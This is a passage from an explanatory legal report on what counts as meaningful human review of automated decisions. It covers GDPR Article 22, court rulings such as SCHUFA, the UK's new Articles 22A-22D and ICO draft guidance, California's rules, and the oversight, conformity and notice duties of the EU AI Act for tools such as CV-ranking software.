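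An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

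All of these duties depend on the word "solely", which the barristers' chambers Cloisters calls a long-standing concern in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If any human involvement were enough, a company could avoid having to fit one of the three cases or offer an appeal by paying an employee to click "confirm" on every refusal, which might well cost less than complying.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance on human review for London's local authorities, separates two legal roles for review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. An organisation interested only in the first role has little reason to care how well its reviewers perform the second. But a decision that falls outside Article 22 is still subject to the rest of the GDPR, so the organisation must use data lawfully, fairly and accurately, and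 be able to demonstrate that it does.

Organisations' own labels make the extent of automated decision-making hard to measure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, reported in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. The ICO noted that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and inferred that many systems retain some human involvement. In another survey it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, 67% said they checked them significantly, and 2% reported no oversight.

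These figures don't show whether the checking would satisfy the law. According to Bank of England figures in the same assessment, 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The legal status of the rest depends largely on what the people involved actually do.

### When a score is already a decision

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that its software only prepares a decision that someone else takes. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

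A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against the agency, and OQ went to court.

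The Court of Justice held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role in the bank's decision, so producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

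The Court worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

After the judgment, a human reviewer further along the chain gives a scoring agency less protection from the rules on automated decisions. The Court classified SCHUFA's score without asking how carefully a bank employee had read OQ's application. If lenders draw strongly on a score, the agency may be taking automated decisions even though every lender employs people to approve loans. The Court did not say what share of refusals makes reliance "strong", and "almost all" leaves it arguable whether a lender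 that departs from the score in a fifth of cases meets that test.

The reasoning fits a background-checking company that sells its own scores to many employers, because that company resembles SCHUFA. It fits less well when an employer scores its own applicants, because the same organisation calculates the score and makes the decision, and it can explain both. The main issue is then whether the employer's reviewer had any real influence.

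### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this issue in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because it found the human intervention little more than symbolic.

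The two courts disagreed mainly about what Uber had to prove. The appeal court wanted to know what the employees had assessed and what qualified them to assess it, and Uber had not provided enough evidence of either. Uber showed that it had a team and a procedure for human review, but not that anyone had carried out the review in these drivers' cases.

In the related judgments, the appeal court also applied Article 22 to systems that affected drivers' work and pay, where the companies could point to even less human involvement. Ola had to explain its use of earnings profiles and of scores estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. These rulings came before SCHUFA and do not bind courts outside the Netherlands, but they show how a court can examine a reviewer's work instead of relying on the reviewer's job title.

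In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

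An explanation of how software scored an applicant lets them discover that the score rests on a debt they never owed. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so a company that successfully claims meaningful human review may escape the duty to explain. If the review was only nominal, a rejected applicant can be worse off than with no reviewer, because they get neither a real human judgement nor an explanation.

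In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The article would become a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Even if adopted as proposed, it would not remove the incentive to add a reviewer, because it keeps the word "solely".

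### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling.

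Organisations may now take solely automated decisions with significant effects more freely than before. Article 22B still prohibits such decisions when they use sensitive data, with some exceptions. It also bars organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes. For other decisions, Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about the decisions taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the ICO as describing this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

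The change makes it easier to admit that a decision is automated. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Reading each one for three minutes would take 500 hours. If the company instead rejected most applicants automatically and 300 of them asked for a person to look again, reviewing those applications for 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, plus the work of providing the other safeguards. The company would then have less reason to pretend that a recruiter considered everyone. But the applicants who ask for a review would probably be those who understood the notice and felt confident enough to object, and the software may have made just as many mistakes about the others.

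Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to settle whether a disputed practice qualifies, or to lower the standard for meaningful involvement.

The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the equivalent rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process in which an official could have opened a file but never did would arguably satisfy that wording. Parliament did not use the same wording for employers and banks, which is a good reason to read "meaningful human involvement" as requiring a person to do something.

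### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on how much a human reviewer must do. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They need enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They should also consider the data and other factors behind the decision.

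The ICO expects a reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. A human on the loop who can reverse a rejection only after the applicant has received it would not take the rejection outside the rules. The engineers who designed the system would not either, because they did their work before anyone applied. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

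The ICO's list covers two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, the power to change an outcome and the knowledge needed to judge it. It covers a reviewer's exhaustion or conflicting aims less fully. The ICO describes the list as non-exhaustive, so a court or regulator could also take those factors into account.

Requiring a review of every decision can mean catching fewer errors. In the earlier staffing example, ten reviewers who concentrated on flagged cases left fewer errors than 84 reviewers who checked everything. The organisation could still use the smaller team, but under the draft guidance the unflagged decisions would be solely automated. If they had significant effects, the organisation would have to provide the Article 22C safeguards to the people whose cases nobody reviewed. That seems fair, since a low overall error rate does little to help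 someone whose own case was decided wrongly.

In the ICO's view, some automated results are not decisions. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that refuses the others is only applying a human rule. The ICO's *Key findings* treats yes-or-no questions about an applicant's right to work in the same way, because the software doesn't evaluate the applicant. But when a manager sets a cut-off score of 60, the result is still an automated decision, because the software evaluates each person to determine who falls below it.

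The guidance was still unfinished, according to the latest information available from the regulator. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 13 November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that the Information Commission had taken over from the ICO on 30 September with the same role and powers.

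Organisations therefore have a law in force but only a draft interpretation of it. According to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance remains available until the new version is final, and the new version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Such a code has more weight because the regulator takes it into account in enforcement (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In October and November 2026, the regulator also collected evidence on AI agents for the code. Agents will make it harder to review every decision, because one task can contain many choices about a person before anyone sees a result.

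### What recruiters did in practice

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of recruitment, alongside the draft. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. They took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or examine what happened to applicants. The study can't show how common each practice is across the economy. Employers with something to hide were probably less willing to talk.

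Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. They typically required hiring managers to view applicants' scores on a dashboard and manually select who went to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the study's chapter on review, found that employers were often using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on the applicants with the highest scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those with the lowest.

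One case study describes a tool that labels applicants red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads only the green applications and perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager had the information, the training and apparently the authority to change the result.

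In the ICO's contrasting example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter reviews every applicant's score, profile and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each person progresses. In a single hiring round under the same manager, a successful applicant may receive a human decision while an unsuccessful one receives an automated decision.

Employers save time mainly by not reading the applications that the software ranks low, so nobody notices when it wrongly ranks an applicant near the bottom. The ICO found that efficiency and meaningful review conflicted most when employers rejected people.

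The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The regulator doesn't object to this in principle. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that an employer may reject applicants who score below a set threshold before a recruiter can review their applications, provided that safeguards are in place.

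The ICO said employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. Many had done neither, because they did not believe the rules applied to them. Their privacy notices often contained only general information about the tools or a reference to another company's policy. But many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

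The ICO also asked employers to expand their monitoring for bias and to assess data protection risks more thoroughly. Not all had completed a full impact assessment before they started to process applicants' data. Companies that sell recruitment tools were asked to review how they design and market them. The law firm DLA Piper reads the study as a strong signal that enforcement may follow against employers that fall short (*UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, 2026).

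### California's definition and a comparison

California's binding rules on automated decision-making technology include a test for human involvement. The state's privacy agency completed the rules in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare.

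Human review takes a tool outside this definition only if the reviewer meets three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If nobody meets these requirements, the business must notify people before using the tool, tell them on request how it used the tool on them, and in many cases let them opt out.

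An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially *facilitates* human decisions. Dropping that provision made the reviewer much more important, because a tool that strongly influences an attentive person now falls outside the rules. Friedler's objection to the "principal basis" test for US federal agencies also applies here, since it is easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than how much a person contributed.

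Suppose a recruiter uses software to rank 1,000 applicants, opens the top 50 applications and rejects the other 950 unread. The table shows how each test applies to those 950 rejections.

| Rules | Human involvement that takes a decision outside them | Result for the 950 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Enough real influence that the decision is not based solely on automated processing | Covered; unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies |
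| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision; in the ICO's draft, for each person | Covered; generally lawful with the four safeguards, but restricted if sensitive data is used |
| California | Understanding of the output, analysis of it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Covered if the business is subject to the state's privacy law; notice and access duties apply, and an opt-out unless an exception does |

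The recruiter fails every test, but the consequences differ by jurisdiction. An EU employer would have to justify using automation at all. The ICO, the UK regulator, considers consent and contract unlikely to be appropriate grounds for processing applicants' data in most recruitment. If an EU authority took a similar view of the consent and contract exceptions in Article 22, the employer would need a national law that authorised the rejections. A UK employer could carry on, provided it told applicants about the automated decisions and gave them a way to challenge the result. In California, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out from some hiring tools if the tools work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

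Small changes to the example make the answer less certain. If the recruiter opened all 950 applications for ten seconds each, a court would have to decide whether that was long enough for any real consideration. Ten seconds might be enough if the post requires a surgeon's licence, which a recruiter can find quickly, but would hardly be enough if it depends on a written account of leadership experience. If the recruiter read all 950 carefully and agreed with the software every time, the review could be meaningful under all three sets of rules and still be useless at catching errors, because none of the three tests sets a minimum detection rate.

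### Records that could prove meaningful review

The GDPR's accountability principle, which the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA, requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A company that keeps no record of its reviewers' work will therefore struggle to show that the work was meaningful. Four kinds of record are useful, but none is conclusive alone.

*Override rates* show whether reviewers ever change the result but, like the approval rates for coding agents, don't show whether they are paying attention. An overall rate can also hide what happens to rejected applicants. Suppose the recruiter turns down 20 of the top 50 and accepts none of the other 950. The override rate is 40% among the top 50, which looks like vigorous review, but zero among the applicants the software ranked low, and 2% overall. An organisation should report the rate separately for favourable and unfavourable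 outputs, because the SCHUFA judgment depended on what happened after a low score.

*Time per case* is better evidence that review didn't happen than that it did. A recruiter who rejected 950 applicants in 40 minutes spent about 2.5 seconds on each and can't have weighed their answers. Even if the log shows three minutes per case, the recruiter may not have spent that time reading. Averages can also mislead, since long reviews of the top 50 applicants can raise the overall figure. The software should record which documents the recruiter opened and whether they did so before or after deciding.

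Job descriptions and procedures can set out a reviewer's *authority* to disagree with the system, but they do not show that it is safe to do so. Better evidence would be cases in which a reviewer overruled the system, the decision stood and the reviewer suffered no penalty. A small organisation may have few such cases even if its reviewers are free to disagree.

Training records show that a reviewer attended a course, but not that they understood this particular tool, especially after the vendor updated it. A test of whether the reviewer catches planted errors, including applicants wrongly ranked low, would be more informative than a certificate.

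The records are more convincing when they concern the same decision. For one rejected applicant, an employer might show that a trained recruiter opened the CV before rejecting it, spent four minutes on it, and wrote that the applicant lacked experience of night shifts, which the post required. It might add that the same recruiter had reversed 12 low rankings that month without needing a manager's permission. The recruiter could still have written the reason to justify the software's suggestion. To help test for that, a second recruiter could read a sample of rejected applications without the scores, as in the monitoring of the CV tool. Disagreements would identify rejections for the employer to reopen, though they wouldn't prove that the first review was a formality, because recruiters often disagree anyway.

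## What the EU AI Act requires beyond a committee and a reviewer

The main safety duties in the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, depend on what an AI system is for, and a company can't avoid them by having a person check the output. Under data protection law, by contrast, a careful enough human review can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions.

The Act divides these duties mainly between two kinds of organisation. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. If an employer buys software that ranks CVs, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Both have duties when the system is *high-risk*, a category that covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. The duties for the listed uses, which include recruitment, will apply from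 2 December 2027.

### What the provider must build and run

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
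- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A vendor of CV-ranking software could hide each score until the recruiter has opened the CV, or tell employers in the manual to read the CV first. Either might count as an oversight measure, but the second depends on recruiters following the manual.

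The Act prescribes a specific review procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, the Act doesn't set a number of reviewers, a minimum time per case or a detection rate.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for developing and maintaining its AI. These must cover testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and communication with authorities, among other things. They must also specify which managers and staff are responsible for each part. A centre of excellence may already have documents covering many of these subjects. But in a company that only buys AI, the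 centre governs the company's use of it and not the vendor's development process, which Article 17 regulates.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current wording. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell certain people that the system is in use.

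The competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires of reviewers are close to the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful review. The "support" it also requires could include enough time to do the work, but the Act doesn't say so, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Article 26 doesn't address a reviewer's conflicting aims, such as a recruiter's need to fill a post quickly.

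Some deployers must also assess how the system affects fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes who could be affected, the specific risks to them, how human oversight will work, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must report the results to an outside authority. A bank that scores loan applicants has to do this assessment, but a private company that ranks job applicants does not unless it provides public services.

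### Why a reviewer doesn't change the classification

The Act lists sensitive uses in Annex III, under eight areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because it can't change the provider's intended purpose for the system. The guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under Kupor's guidance on US federal hiring, by contrast, an official's independent review can take a ranking tool out of the stricter tier.

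The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the Act. They also appear to be unfinished, as the Commission's page for them still presents a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and two compliance publications, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) and Secure Privacy (2026), report that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

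The Commission has promised further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, and separate ones on how responsibility passes along the supply chain, but neither set seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the guidelines the Commission published for providers and deployers in July concern the Act's transparency duties, such as helping people recognise when they are interacting with AI. They don't explain how to carry out Article 14 or Article 26.

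### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).

- *It performs a narrow procedural task.* Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could qualify. Software that scores or ranks them would not.
- *It improves the result of a completed human activity.* It might make a written decision clearer, but it can't replace the conclusion with a materially different one.
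- *It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.* It might show a benefits office that an official's completed decisions differ from similar earlier ones. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- *It performs a preparatory task.* It might find the legal provisions that an official needs, without evaluating the case.

The kind of human involvement matters here because it helps show what the system's task is. Under the second and third conditions, a person must finish the assessment before the AI contributes. The European Commission interprets "proper" review under the third condition as meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must consider the AI's result together with the material behind the original assessment. A provider can't qualify just by adding an instruction that a human must approve each output.

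The CV-ranking tool doesn't qualify for the exceptions. Ranking involves a judgement about the applicants, so it is more than a narrow procedural task. It happens before the recruiter decides, so it doesn't improve a finished decision. It also goes beyond preparation because it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. Even if the vendor could overcome these objections, no system that profiles people can use the exceptions, and evaluating applicants' likely performance from their personal data is profiling.

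The bar on profiling can also apply to tools that assess the reviewers. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The software might otherwise meet the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

Splitting the tool into parts doesn't help either. Suppose one component extracts work history from CVs, a second compares it with the job description, and an AI agent combines the results into a shortlist. The first component might look procedural on its own, but under the draft guidelines, an authority would assess the whole configuration if the joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

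The provider itself decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. An authority can require corrections and impose a fine if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. US federal agencies also classify their own AI, as the dispute over the "principal basis" test showed. Under the EU rules, a centre of excellence can at least look up a vendor's claim to an exception in the database before approving a purchase.

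### A CV-ranking tool with both internal controls

Suppose a private employer's centre of excellence has approved the CV-ranking tool after checks like those described earlier, and a trained recruiter reviews every ranking and can change it. The table compares these arrangements with the duties that will apply from December 2027.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the internal process supplies | What may still be missing |
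|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Vendor | The centre's tests and approval | The vendor's assessment against the Act, its signed declaration and the CE mark |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Vendor | Perhaps answers to a supplier questionnaire | A working system for developing and maintaining the tool |
| Oversight by design (Article 14) | Vendor | A recruiter who can change the ranking | Clear limitations, aids to interpretation, and functions to override and stop the tool |
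| Registration (Article 49) | Vendor; also the employer if it is a public authority | An entry in the company's own AI inventory | An entry in the EU database |
| Oversight staff (Article 26) | Employer | A trained recruiter with authority to disagree | Evidence that the recruiter has enough support |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Vendor and employer, for the logs each controls | The approval file and perhaps a record of overrides | The tool's automatic logs, generally for at least six months |
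| Notice to candidates (Article 26) | Employer | Possibly a general privacy notice | Notice that a high-risk system helps make the decision about them |
| Notice to workers (Article 26) | Employer | Often an internal announcement | Notice to affected workers and their representatives before use |
| Incident reports (Articles 26 and 73) | Employer and vendor | An internal incident log | A report to the vendor and the authorities |
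| Explanation (Article 86) | Employer | The recruiter's reason for the rejection | An account of what part the tool played |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and certain other deployers | The centre's impact assessment | Nothing for this employer; a public body would have to notify the authority |

The employer can't supply the first four items by improving its own review. If the vendor has never assessed the tool against the Act, a second recruiter or a stricter approval committee won't fix that. The centre can ask for the declaration of conformity, check the database entry and refuse to buy the tool if either is missing. It should also make sure the contract gives the employer access to the logs, because many hiring tools run on the vendor's servers.

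The notices take little work by comparison. The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. The duty to notify workers applies when existing staff are subject to the system, for instance when they apply for internal posts through the same software.

Incident reporting is harder because someone has to recognise an incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A tool that systematically ranked women too low could therefore cause a serious incident. The employer needs to compare results between groups to detect this. Once it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor and then the authorities. The vendor generally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident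 to report it.

Under the GDPR, meaningful human review may remove the specific duty to explain a decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes this gap. It lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

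### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an employer can take on the vendor's duties without intending to enter the software business. The Commission's draft guidelines describe three ways this can happen.

The first is to put the employer's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. For example, a recruitment agency might use another company's software to sell clients a ranking service under its own brand. The two companies can divide the compliance work differently by contract.

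A deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If the centre's engineers retrained the ranking model on the company's past hires, the change could easily count as substantial. It might not if the vendor had designed the tool for such retraining and assessed it on that basis.

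The third way to become a provider is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a company licenses a general chatbot for drafting emails, and one of its recruiters writes a prompt that makes it score CVs. If the vendor had clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the company has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. But if the vendor's sales material shows the chatbot ranking applicants, the Commission would treat the vendor's system as high-risk even if its terms of service exclude recruitment.

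A company that builds its own ranking tool is a provider from the start, even if it only uses the tool internally. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard, gives an in-house system deployed for internal use as an example of putting AI into service. Some centres build systems as well as approve them, as GitLab's central team does. If such a team built a CV-ranking tool for use in the EU, the company would have the vendor's duties in the table as well as the employer's.

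An approval form should therefore ask whether anyone will rebrand, retrain or repurpose the system, and the centre should ask again when the use changes. Shadow AI makes this difficult because staff who use AI without approval don't submit the form. It isn't clear how an authority would treat one recruiter's unauthorised use of a chatbot, though the promised guidelines on Article 25 may help.

### Providers assess most listed systems themselves

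Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider carries out this assessment itself, under a procedure the Act calls "internal control".

The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, including those on human oversight. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, and no outside body has to examine the system first.

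Biometric systems are the exception, because their provider can choose internal control only if it applies the relevant European standards or official common specifications. Otherwise, it needs an independent assessor, known as a notified body. AI in regulated products is high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment under its own safety law, as many medical devices do. An outside body may therefore assess the software that looks for bleeding on a CT scan, while the vendor of the CV-ranking tool assesses its own product.

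So the Act itself depends heavily on internal governance. Unlike a voluntary programme, it determines what the provider must check and requires the provider to keep the evidence, generally for ten years. An authority can demand that evidence and punish the provider if it is inadequate. In Bovens's terms, the provider now answers to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. But the authority may not look at a particular system until somebody complains or something goes wrong, and by then employers may have used the system on thousands of applicants.

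### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general, and the Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical specifications. Providers don't have to follow the resulting *harmonised standards*. But if a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that, under this presumption of conformity, authorities would have to prove that the provider does not comply.

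The first standard to reach this stage, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to demonstrate compliance with Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. People still refer to it by its draft name, prEN 18286.

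Many companies have or are considering certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found the company's management system in line with the standard. It doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the European Commission has not cited the standard for this purpose. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why it asked for a new standard.

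The 2025 draft of the European standard defines "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also counts customers' expectations. An employer might be pleased with a ranking tool that quickly rejects 95% of applicants, but its satisfaction would not help the vendor show quality under the draft. Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful, and an annex maps the draft's clauses to that standard.

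The new standard covers only the provider's management system. It doesn't establish that a particular CV-ranking tool is accurate or that recruiters can oversee it, and it doesn't give an employer a presumption that it meets its own duties under Article 26.

Human oversight will have a separate standard, prEN 18229-3. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), was still referring to a draft that combined human oversight with logging and transparency. It published its own oversight guideline to help companies until the European standards were ready.

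The draft's table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, much like the sampling, flagging and live monitoring described earlier. It also lists clauses on reaction time, overload, cases in which a person can't technically intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. If the final text requires a meaningful test for automation bias, Article 14 could become considerably more demanding in practice.

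Standards bodies are private organisations, and most people affected by AI have no part in their work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN sells the draft standard on human oversight from €105.20, so a rejected applicant would have to pay to find out what the vendor should have tested.

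### Dates, authorities and fines

The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the supporting standards in April and August 2025. All but the quality management standard were still in development in October 2026.

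Partly because of the delay, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool for years without the new protections, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design. Data protection law still applies to the tool.

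National *market surveillance authorities*, the kind of bodies that check whether products on sale are safe, will enforce most of the high-risk rules. They can demand a provider's documentation, order it to correct a system and have the system taken off the market. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act can complain to them. For some uses the authority is an existing regulator, such as a financial supervisor for banks.

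A provider or deployer that breaks its main high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%. The highest fines, up to €35 million or 7%, are for practices that the Act bans. An authority sets each fine based on factors such as the seriousness of the breach and whether it was deliberate.

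### Can anyone test whether the oversight works?

Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't define how effective the oversight has to be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that this requirement is hard to check with traditional compliance testing. An inspector can check that a stop button exists and works. It is much harder to check whether recruiters properly understand a model's limitations or remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

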